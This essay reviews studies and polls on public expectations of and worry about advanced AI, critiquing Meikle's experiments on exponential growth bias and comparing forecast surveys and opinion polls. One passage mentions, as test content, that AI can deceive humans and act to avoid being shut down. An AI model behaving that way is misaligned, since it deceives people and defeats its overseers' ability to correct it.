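In Study 4, the participants supplied the assumptions themselves. They first read a definition of intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex goals". They then judged whether humans or computers are more intelligent, and whether the difference is a factor of 100, 1,000 or a million. Finally, they chose 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250% as the rate at which computers become more intelligent each year.

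Meikle next showed participants what their two answers implied after 50 years. Suppose a participant had said that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improve by 50% a year. Over 50 years, that growth would multiply the computers' intelligence by 1.5⁵⁰, or about 638 million. Since they started 1,000 times less intelligent than humans, computers would end up about 640,000 times more intelligent (Meikle rounded this to 600,000). Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that their own implied result would happen.

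A second group answered the same questions with the word "chimpanzee" in place of "human". If people merely distrusted large numbers or compound growth, they should have been equally sceptical about both species. Meikle expected more resistance to the result about humans, because people like to feel competent and powerful. He thought the effect would be small, so he recruited 802 participants to detect it.

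He was right about both. Average agreement was 4.29 when the result was about humans and 4.54 when it was about chimpanzees (p = 0.024), a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Among the 318 participants who had chosen a growth rate of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees (p = 0.002), a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations.

But all four averages are above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole leaned slightly towards accepting the results, including those about humans. Many individuals must have disagreed, since the ratings were widely spread, but the averages support only the claim that people accept a result about humans somewhat less readily than one about chimpanzees. The University of Kansas release makes the stronger claim that people reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress.

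It makes sense to look separately at participants who chose high rates, because those who chose low rates may have had no unwelcome result to reject. At 1% a year, computers become only 1.6 times as intelligent in 50 years, so participants who put humans well ahead at the start still saw humans well ahead at the end. At 50% or more, computers end up ahead under every possible combination of answers, even if they start a million times behind. Meikle also predicted in advance that the difference would be larger among participants who chose high rates.

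However, participants chose their rates after they had started answering about one species or the other. The people who chose high rates in one group may therefore have differed in other ways from those who chose high rates in the other group, and assigning people to groups only partly guards against such differences.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate for people who chose 1% or 25%. If the same share of both groups chose high rates, these people averaged about 4.28 for humans and 4.31 for chimpanzees, which is almost the same. Agreement about humans was therefore similar at low and high rates, while agreement about chimpanzees was much higher among people who chose high rates. This could still be motivated reasoning, if people who believe in fast progress withhold agreement only when the forecast is about humans. But there is no sign that people became less accepting as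 the forecast for humans grew more extreme.

Meikle's explanation also depends on how the two groups felt, which he did not ask them. He writes that being overtaken is "presumably" more unpleasant when it happens to humans. That seems likely, but the two questions differ in other ways. More participants probably thought that computers had already overtaken chimpanzees, so for them the result meant only that an existing lead would grow. Others may believe that human intelligence includes abilities that faster computers will never have. Such a belief might be wrong, but a person can hold it without wanting it to be true. The press release mentions a question about positive feelings, which suggests that the later article looked at participants' feelings more closely.

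### Good reasons to refuse a compounded result

A participant who chooses 50% a year and then refuses to believe in computers 640,000 times more intelligent than humans may have decided, on seeing the result, that 50% was a bad guess. People often test an assumption by checking whether it implies something absurd. Meikle's procedure gave participants no chance to go back and change their answers, so a change of mind could look like a contradiction.

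The first answers could only be rough, because intelligence has no agreed unit. A chip can have 50% more transistors than last year's, but it is unclear what would make a computer 50% better at accomplishing complex goals, let alone 640,000 times better than a person. Meikle concedes that participants may not have placed human and computer intelligence on the same scale.

The menu made the problem worse because it offered nothing between 1% and 25%. A person might think that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improve by about 10% a year. At that rate, humans would still be about eight and a half times ahead after 50 years. Under Meikle's calculation, rounding down to 1% leaves humans about 600 times ahead, while rounding up to 25% leaves computers 70 times ahead. She could reasonably disagree with both results. The steps are even larger at higher rates,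 and moving from 50% to 100% increases the computers' lead from 640,000 times to more than a trillion.

The participants had also never agreed that growth would continue at the same rate. They were asked how fast computers "become" more intelligent each year, which most people would take to mean now. Meikle introduced the 50-year period. Someone who thinks computers are improving by 50% a year but expects the pace to slow within a decade can consistently accept the growth rate and reject the result. Even the present pace is disputed, and *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) denies that the growth is exponential.

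Meikle's favourite illustration of exponential growth bias has the same weakness. In the press release, which is about people's failure to grasp exponential growth, he asks whether you would rather have a billion dollars or the money from doubling a penny 64 times. He says people intuitively prefer the billion, but the penny becomes "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, which is a million times more, or about twenty more doublings. The digits are right, so somebody probably did the calculation and misread the size of the number.

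The correct sum is more than a thousand times the yearly output of the world economy. Nobody could pay it, so anyone who really received this offer should take the billion. People who prefer the billion may not know how large 2⁶⁴ is, but they would be right to suspect that the doubling will stop long before the end. A participant who rejects a trillionfold advantage for computers may also suspect that the doubling will stop early.

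### Good and bad versions of the same forecast

Studies 5 and 6 tested for motivated reasoning by describing the same technological development with a good or a bad consequence. In Study 5, 639 people rated four forecasts dated between 2040 and 2080. A control group read neutral versions, for example that computers will be far more capable than humans in every way by 2080. A second group read that this would allow computers to solve problems such as world hunger, and a third group read that it would allow computers to govern humans. Before each rating, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if the forecast were true.

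Average agreement on the 7-point scale was 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the good ones and 3.66 for the bad ones. Meikle takes this as evidence that people reject unpleasant implications. But the bad versions also claim more than the neutral ones. The probability that two things both happen cannot be higher than the probability of either one, so a careful reader with no preference about the outcome should agree less with a forecast of capable machines and mass unemployment than with a forecast of capable machines alone.

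Meikle partly answers this, because the good versions also add a claim and people believed them as much as the neutral ones. But some of the added claims require more to happen than others. One forecast says that only self-driving cars will be on the road by 2040. The good version adds that passengers can sleep, eat or watch films on the way, which follows almost automatically. The bad version adds that humans are no longer permitted to drive, which would take a political decision. Similarly, a person can expect very capable computers but doubt that people would let them govern.

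People believed the good versions no more than the neutral ones, although wishful thinking should have raised belief in them, since most people would like to see an end to world hunger. Wishful thinking could explain at most the difference between the neutral and bad versions, which was half a point on the scale. The neutral forecasts, which mentioned no consequences, averaged only just above the midpoint, so much of people's doubt did not come from the bad consequences.

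Study 6 varied both the growth rate and whether its consequences were good or bad, to test whether people are especially reluctant to accept fast growth when it leads to a bad outcome. Its 909 participants read that by 2018 computers would either help humans with, or replace them in, 50,000 of the 125 million jobs in the United States, and that this number would then rise each year by 50,000 jobs, by 10% or by 50%. Participants spent three minutes writing about the benefits or harms of such a world. They then rated a statement that computers would help humans with, or replace them in, essentially all jobs by a certain year, bringing either prosperity and free time or poverty and a loss of autonomy.

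People again believed the good outcome more, with an average of 4.09 against 3.48 for the bad one. The predicted interaction did not appear (p = 0.282), so Meikle found no evidence that a bad outcome made people more resistant to fast growth in particular. He suggests that the sample may have been too small, which is possible, but this was the only study that tested whether his two explanations reinforce each other.

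The wording again favours the good version for a reason unrelated to wishful thinking: computers that help with every job are a much less radical prospect than computers that replace people in every job.

Another problem is that each growth rate came with its own deadline, which was the year 4516 for the constant increase, 2101 for 10% and 2055 for 50%. The last date is wrong, because at 50% a year the number passes 125 million in 2038. The text also presented the new total for 2020 as that year's increase. These errors would have made the arithmetic hard for participants to follow.

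Agreement was highest for the slowest growth, at 3.99, and lowest for the fastest, at 3.63. Meikle reads this as reluctance to accept fast growth, but the slow-growth forecast also had almost 2,500 more years to come true. Surprisingly, agreement was only about a third of a point higher with the extra time, at the midpoint of the scale. If people doubted the forecast mainly because they underestimated the speed of progress, most of them should have found it easy to accept that it would come true by the year 4516. Most of the doubt must therefore have been about something other than speed.

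Across the three studies, the less welcome version always received less agreement, and the differences were small to moderate.

| Study | Less welcome version | More welcome version | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, all participants | 4.29 | 4.54 | 0.16 |
| 4, growth of 50% or more | 4.31 | 4.89 | 0.36 |
| 5, bad and good consequences | 3.66 | 4.15 | 0.38 |
| 6, bad and good consequences | 3.48 | 4.09 | 0.34 |

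In a cleaner experiment, half the participants would read about a forecast's benefits and half about its harms, and then all would rate the same neutral forecast. Any difference in agreement could then not come from an extra claim in the forecast.

### Motivated reasoning as an explanation of scepticism

Motivated reasoning about AI is plausible, even without clean evidence from these experiments. Meikle draws on a large body of research which found that people's predictions tend to follow their preferences. For example, people think they are less likely than their peers to become victims of crime and more likely to do well financially. They also want to be accurate, so their wishes influence them most when the facts are ambiguous, as they are for AI in 2060. In the press release, Meikle compares the public to a person whose lifetime risk of cancer is 40% but who puts it at 20% because he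 feels healthy and doesn't want cancer.

The comparison assumes that the right answer is known. Doctors can estimate the lifetime risk of cancer from millions of past patients, so they can show that someone's estimate of 20% is too low. Nobody has such a figure for the chance that AI will overtake humans by a given year. Without it, a researcher can show that people believe unwelcome forecasts less than welcome ones, but not whether they are too sceptical of the unwelcome ones, too trusting of the welcome ones, or both.

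Meikle also cites a Gallup poll in which most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but not their own. Some of this is probably wishful thinking, but both expectations can be correct. If AI eliminated a quarter of all jobs, three quarters of workers would be right to say that theirs was safe. To be evidence of wishful thinking, the poll would need to show that people in exposed jobs feel as secure as everyone else.

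Wishes can also push forecasts the other way. Meikle suggests that AI experts may expect success too soon because they are working towards it. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025), a review of biases that could distort judgments about advanced AI, describes errors in both directions. People may underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody can remember such an event, or overestimate it because they keep seeing alarming headlines. These are mostly predictions from general psychology, and Roy-Stang and Davies propose studies to test whether they hold for AI.

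Motivated reasoning could explain only some people's apparent lack of concern. A person has to find the prospect of superhuman AI unpleasant before she has a motive to disbelieve it, so she might well tell a pollster that the idea frightens her and that it won't happen. Like exponential growth bias, motivated reasoning affects what people expect, so it cannot explain why someone who already expects advanced AI soon feels calm about it.

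## When the public expects human-level AI

It isn't clear that the public expects advanced AI too late, although exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning would both make people do so. The Americans Meikle surveyed in 2017 gave dates no later than the experts'. In surveys since then, the typical answer has ranged from two years to never, depending on the question.

The earliest dates come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run since 2021. In a one-time supplement, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked Americans when advanced AI would arrive. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked Swedes whether AI would ever do every type of job as well as humans and, if so, when. The Forecasting Research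 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers forecasts of a measured AI skill by a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the American public.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they had to date | Typical answer from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,099 US adults, May–July 2023 | The first "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence", all undefined | 2, 5 and 5 years (medians, leaving out "never") |
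| Fors Connolly and colleagues | 1,026 Swedish adults, June–October 2024 | Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | Never (71.6%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | US public panel, April–May 2026 | AI that succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more | 2037 (median) |

The surveys differ in country, year, recruitment and wording, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a definition. Still, Americans in 2023 expected human-level AI in 2028, while Americans in 2026 did not expect AI to manage a day's programming until 2037. AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, so the later date probably reflects the different question rather than an expectation of slower progress.

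### Two years to an undefined milestone

Each AIMS question began "If you had to guess, how many years from now" and then named one of the three milestones. Pauketat and colleagues left the terms undefined to capture people's own understanding of them. The median estimates were 2025 for artificial general intelligence and 2028 for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

The Sentience Institute notes that these dates are earlier than those of experts and forecasters. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, the December 2023 forecast for artificial general intelligence was August 2032. But both of those questions came with a definition, and the Metaculus forecast for a weaker form of general AI was 2026, close to the public's date. Whether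 the public expected general AI much earlier than Metaculus or at about the same time therefore depends on which definition people had in mind.

Respondents' answers suggest that they weren't using the usual definition of artificial general intelligence. Specialists use the term for AI at or near human level, yet respondents' median date for it was three years earlier than their median date for human-level AI. Their median date for superintelligence, which is supposed to go far beyond human level, was the same year as for human-level AI. Someone who had just met ChatGPT, then about six months old, might reasonably take "general" to mean able to talk about anything, though a forecast of two years would then seem rather long.

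People did think AI was moving quickly. When asked about the pace of development, 49% said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were unsure. "Too fast" is a judgment about what is desirable, so it doesn't measure how much progress a person expects, but people who gave that answer probably thought AI was making more than a little progress.

The newest AIMS wave with published results dates from November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a nationally representative sample of 1,099 Americans with 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They repeat the earlier finding that the public expects advanced AI within two to five years, but this wave's forecasting questions were about when AIs would be sentient (able to have good and bad experiences)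 and when their welfare would become an important issue. The evidence that the public expects human-level AI soon therefore still comes from 2023. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions that the Institute ran a further wave and another supplement in 2025.

The 2024 wave gives another reason to doubt that people apply demanding standards. In the representative sample, 17% thought that sentient AIs already existed and 38% were unsure. Among the Prolific participants, who were far more likely to have conversed with an AI, only 11% thought so. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, although both were meant to represent American adults. A median from a single online panel could therefore be quite inaccurate, even if all respondents understood the terms the same way.

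Taken at face value, the AIMS medians suggest that the public expects advanced AI sooner than experts do. Exponential growth bias predicts the opposite. But the medians don't rule out the bias, because a person who underestimates growth can still give an early date if they think AI is already close to the milestone, and nobody asked the participants how fast they thought AI was improving.

### Most Swedes expect it never

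The Swedish survey used a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom a quarter responded. Respondents answered yes or no to whether AI would ever produce machines able to do "all types of jobs" at a human standard. Only 28.4% said yes, and they then chose one of six periods for when it would happen.

Fors Connolly and colleagues write in their abstract that Swedes expected this development to take more than 20 years, but their table does not support that. Of all respondents, 13.1% expected it within ten years, 9.8% in 11 to 20 years and 5.4% later than that. The AIMS medians exclude people who answered "never". Excluding them from the Swedish data too gives a median of 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. If they are included, the median Swede expects such machines never to exist, so the result depends on a choice that most readers of a headline figure would not notice.

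Exponential growth bias also does not explain "never" answers well. Someone who extends a rising trend in a straight line still predicts that it will reach any fixed level, but at too late a date. Some respondents may have used "will not" for anything too remote to think about, since the survey had no "don't know" option. But most probably believed that machines would never be able to do certain jobs, and correcting their arithmetic would not change that belief.

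The phrase "all types of jobs" makes this answer more likely, because a single exception justifies it. A person can expect AI to replace accountants and translators within five years, doubt that it will ever replace midwives, and truthfully answer no. This kind of wording affects AI researchers' answers too. The survey that gave 2047 for machines better than humans at every task gave 2116 for the point at which every occupation could be fully automated, which makes "never" seem less eccentric. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap of about 69 years as evidence of how strongly framing affects expert forecasts, and notes that experts have no track record in predicting artificial general intelligence. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their question resembles the one about occupations and may have made Swedes more sceptical.

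More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9%) than expected machines that could do all jobs. The two answers are compatible, since a superintelligent machine could still lack the physical skill for some jobs, such as hairdressing. But this result would surprise many specialists, who tend to regard human-level AI as a step towards superintelligence.

The same people were not sceptical about AI in general. Among them, 82.6% expected very significant medical advances, and 57% expected these within ten years. They were more doubtful about changes to society as a whole than about progress in one field. About 40% expected a very large rise in unemployment, and about as many expected a very large improvement in living standards.

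Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. They left out the question about human-level machines because it describes a technical milestone that is neither good nor bad in itself. The analysis of the other five questions produced three groups.

The largest group, 46.7% of respondents, were optimists. Nearly all of them expected medical advances and 60% expected better living standards, but only 21% expected mass unemployment and 11% uncontrollable superintelligence. Another 42.2% were ambivalent. Of these, 81% expected medical advances, while about two thirds expected each of the harms, including uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11.2% were sceptics, who expected few benefits or harms. A third of them expected medical advances, and none expected living standards to improve. The number of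 groups is partly a modelling choice, since three groups fit best on one standard test and four on another.

People who are unconcerned about AI because they think it won't change much would belong with the sceptics, the smallest group. Far more Swedes seem calm because they expect AI to bring mainly benefits. They disagree with worried people about what AI will do, and expecting it sooner might only please them.

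Better-informed people did not expect advanced AI sooner, either. Among Swedes who gave a date, education did not correlate significantly with any of the dates. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly gave slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence (a correlation of 0.14). That correlation is weak and comes from about 300 people, and self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people expect advanced AI late because they haven't heard how fast AI is progressing.

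### A day's work by 2037

To avoid the vagueness of "human-level", the Forecasting Research Institute asked about time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons on software tasks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The panel forecast the longest horizon by the end of 2026 and the year AI would reach eight hours. The public members are weighted to match the US population, but most were especially engaged in earlier studies, so they have probably thought about forecasts more than most people have.

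The public's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI had thus passed the public's year-end forecast less than three weeks after the survey began.

The groups agreed much less about the eight-hour tasks. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach that level by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, but the public's median was 2037. Exponential growth bias should produce this pattern. Going from 1.5 hours to 3 takes only one doubling, so the bias should not matter much, but reaching eight hours takes more doublings, so the error should be larger.

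The size of the error is harder to explain. The table shows each group's forecast for the end of 2026 extended both exponentially and in a straight line.

| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | 8 hours, if growth stays exponential | 8 hours, if growth is a straight line | Median answer for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
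| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |

For the public, linear growth adds 1.5 hours every eight months or slightly more, which covers the remaining five hours by the spring of 2029. Even someone who ignored compounding should therefore have answered 2029, eight years before the public's median. The median expert also gave a later date than linear growth implies, while the superforecasters' answer matched it. The superforecasters presumably understand compounding, so they must have expected growth to slow.

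These figures combine the medians of separate questions, and the person who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other. People may also have used a different line for each answer. Someone who thought that AI had taken three years to get from nothing to 1.5 hours and would keep adding half an hour a year would expect it to reach eight hours in 2039, close to the public's answer. But she would also expect less than two hours at the end of 2026, which doesn't fit the public's answer to that question.

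Many people may have expected one strong model soon and slower progress after it. Or they may have thought that an AI able to work for eight hours, a full working day, could nearly do the whole job, and picked a year that seemed far enough away. The survey cannot separate these explanations from exponential growth bias because, unlike Levy and Tasoff's experiment, it did not specify a growth rate. A version that did would give people the 1.5-hour figure and a doubling time, then ask when AI will reach eight hours.

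### Holding early and late dates at once

Respondents to the two American surveys expected artificial general intelligence in 2025 and AI that can do eight-hour software tasks in 2037. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected them in the opposite order. They expected AI to do the eight-hour tasks by 2030, and their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050, twenty-five years later than the AIMS median for the same term. The panel used a very demanding definition, which required the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

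When "human-level AI" is left undefined, people can choose an easy version of it or judge by how impressive AI seems at the moment. A concrete task makes them think about what could go wrong. A program that works for eight hours has to catch its own mistakes, and anyone who has seen a chatbot invent a reference can imagine it failing to. The same person could therefore give an early date for human-level AI and a late one for the more modest task, although no survey here put both questions to the same people.

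Many answers may also be guesses by people with no settled opinion. The AIMS questions asked for a guess, and five years is a natural one. But people's answers to different questions are related. In Sweden, people who gave a late date for machines that could do all jobs also tended to give a late date for superintelligence (a correlation of 0.70), and the dates for unemployment and damage to democracy were also correlated. Many people seem to have a general sense that AI's effects are near or distant, which they turn into a number when asked. Researchers could learn something about people's mood from such a number, but little about how they extend a trend.

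Even specialists don't base their dates for human-level AI solely on measured progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expect human-level AI after 2030 tend to forecast slower gains on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), but that they needn't. Someone can expect rapid gains and still give a late date because they think the tests are a poor guide to human-level ability. The paper gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that advanced AI is several decades away. Members of the public may reason the same way, in less detail, when they see AI pass an exam and remain unimpressed.

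People also disagree about what would follow from human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The public's average was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for experts and 7.89 for superforecasters. Over the previous nine months, the experts' average had risen by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while the public's had changed by only 0.07. If Americans in 2023 held similar views, many of them expected human-level AI by 2028 but thought that AI in 2040 would be closer in importance to credit cards than to electricity.

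## How much people worry about AI, and why some do not

The American public rates AI's future importance lower than experts do, but many Americans are worried about AI. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 73% saw a "high risk" of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

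Other polls that autumn gave similar results. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC Center poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, most of whom worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though very few wanted to stop AI completely.

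The share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. In a poll for Politico on 13–15 September, the firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults about the risk of AI destroying humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Those answers total 63%, or 37% without "moderate", which is close to the ABC poll's 33%. Public First also polled Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each of the six countries, between 55% and 65% chose one of those three answers, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news article.

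Most of the detailed polling comes from the United States, and people elsewhere are less worried. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports for Gallup that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in Western ones.

### Concern over time

Only polls that repeat the same question can show whether concern has grown. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm or good in people's own daily lives, and Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026) reports the results of its March poll of 1,397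 adults. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good in general (Gallup, 2026). Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) gives Gallup's figures on workers' fears about their own jobs.

| Answer | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| AI will mean fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |
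| More harm than good in own daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Birnbaum |
| More harm than good in general | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| Worried that technology will make own job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) | Saad |

All five figures rose, but not steadily. Gallup's fell from 40% in 2023 before recovering to 39%. In Pew's data, most of the rise among people over 30 came between 2021 and 2023, while concern among younger adults kept rising, reaching 55% in 2026.

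The longest series of polls on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks people how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults, of whom 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In a smaller YouGov (2023) poll that November, the figures were 18% and 25%. In 2025, YouGov reported that concern had risen during the year. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

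The wording leaves some doubt about how likely these people think the end of humanity is. One person may say she is very concerned because she thinks it is likely, and another because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely.

### Worry with and without a prompt

Americans say they are concerned about most of the harms pollsters ask about. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 77% of 4,446 adults worried about AI stirring up political chaos, 71% about it putting too many people out of work permanently, and 61% about the electricity it needs. When YouGov asked about technology in general in March 2026, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. Fewer (41%) were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

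Pew has also asked people to describe the main risks of AI in their own words. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the answers in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. People mostly feared that AI would erode human abilities, such as creativity and critical thinking, and that humans would lose control over it. One teacher worried that children would never learn to struggle with a problem. A notable share mentioned the films *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some people think of rogue machines unprompted, but fears about everyday life were more common.

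In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. describes an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on reasoning. Its 403 American participants read about 16 possible problems in random order and rated their concern about each. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Job losses came fourth, and humans handing more and more control to AI came seventh. But the differences were small, and participants were on average at least "somewhat concerned" about every problem except the suffering of AI systems.

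The participants worried more about society than about themselves. Before they read about the 16 problems, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. 2.4% were more worried for themselves. The sample was small and came from an online recruitment platform, but larger polls show the same gap. In the ABC poll, 50% thought AI was good for them personally and 42% thought it was good for society.

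The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, commissioned a more detailed poll on the subject from Bryson Gillette. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which works autonomously as well as skilled humans across many tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental work. The descriptions mentioned both benefits and risks.

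Two thirds of respondents (66%) thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI. Almost as many (61%) said the same about the transformation of human society and values, a much vaguer and milder danger. The similar figures suggest that many people were expressing general unease rather than weighing each risk. Most (83%) also thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop Expert-level AI.

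Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both. They may want a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have approved of anything that sounded careful. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. Support for a pause may have been higher in the Institute's survey partly because of its wording, since few people would object to waiting for proof of safety.

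People who knew more about what AI can do were more worried. Among those with high scores on a 16-question test, 79% saw extinction as a good reason not to build Superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. However, people earned points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who had read about such behaviour would score higher and also have more cause for worry. In the Clearer Thinking study, people's own ratings of their knowledge did not predict their concern.

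### Worry and priority

Whether people treat AI as a priority depends largely on whether they have to choose between concerns. Every year, Chapman University asks Americans how afraid they are of each item on a long list. In the spring of 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, both ahead of climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt government officials ranked first, as usual. Fears about AI had never reached the top ten before.

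People can fear many things at once, but when they vote they have to decide which matter most. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, in late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, most did not put AI among their top two issues. They made up 25% of all voters, leaving only about 2% who did both. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction therefore made AI a top issue, hardly more than among voters as a whole. This is the clearest evidence that people can worry about AI without making it a priority. It is also a reason to doubt that all 27% meant what they said, because someone who truly expected extinction would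 probably rank it above everyday issues such as petrol prices.

The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is a harsh reading, because voters may choose issues on which the parties differ or on which the voters think a government can achieve something. Two thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, brought up *The Terminator*, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was heading. He is concerned about AI but would have little reason to vote on it.

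Chris McGuire notes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI doesn't appear in Gallup's tracking of the issues that matter most to Americans. But he predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, because job losses and other disruptions will have become personal by then. The finding that people worry more about society than about themselves fits his account of why AI ranks low today, but it doesn't show that the disruptions will come by 2028.

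None of these polls measured what people would do. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of research on public attitudes, that attitudes don't translate directly into behaviour. The nearest thing to action in the polls is opposition to data centres. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. These are concerns about living near a data centre, and people would have them even if AI never improved again.

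### Why some people reject the warning about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 people recruited through Prolific to explain their answers. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

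The reasons fall into four broad groups. A comment could count towards more than one category.

| Kind of reason | Category | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems come first | Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| Doubt about capability | AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| | AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| | AI has no physical body | 0.6% |
| Doubt about danger | AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
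| | AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| | The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| Trust in human control | Humans will control AI | 8.8% |

The largest category arose partly because the statement prompted people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to the comparison, and some of them might still want action on AI. Others brought up climate change. People younger than the median age of 30 gave reasons in this category more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%), but Moss and Sleegers found this difference in an exploratory analysis and want a larger study to confirm it.

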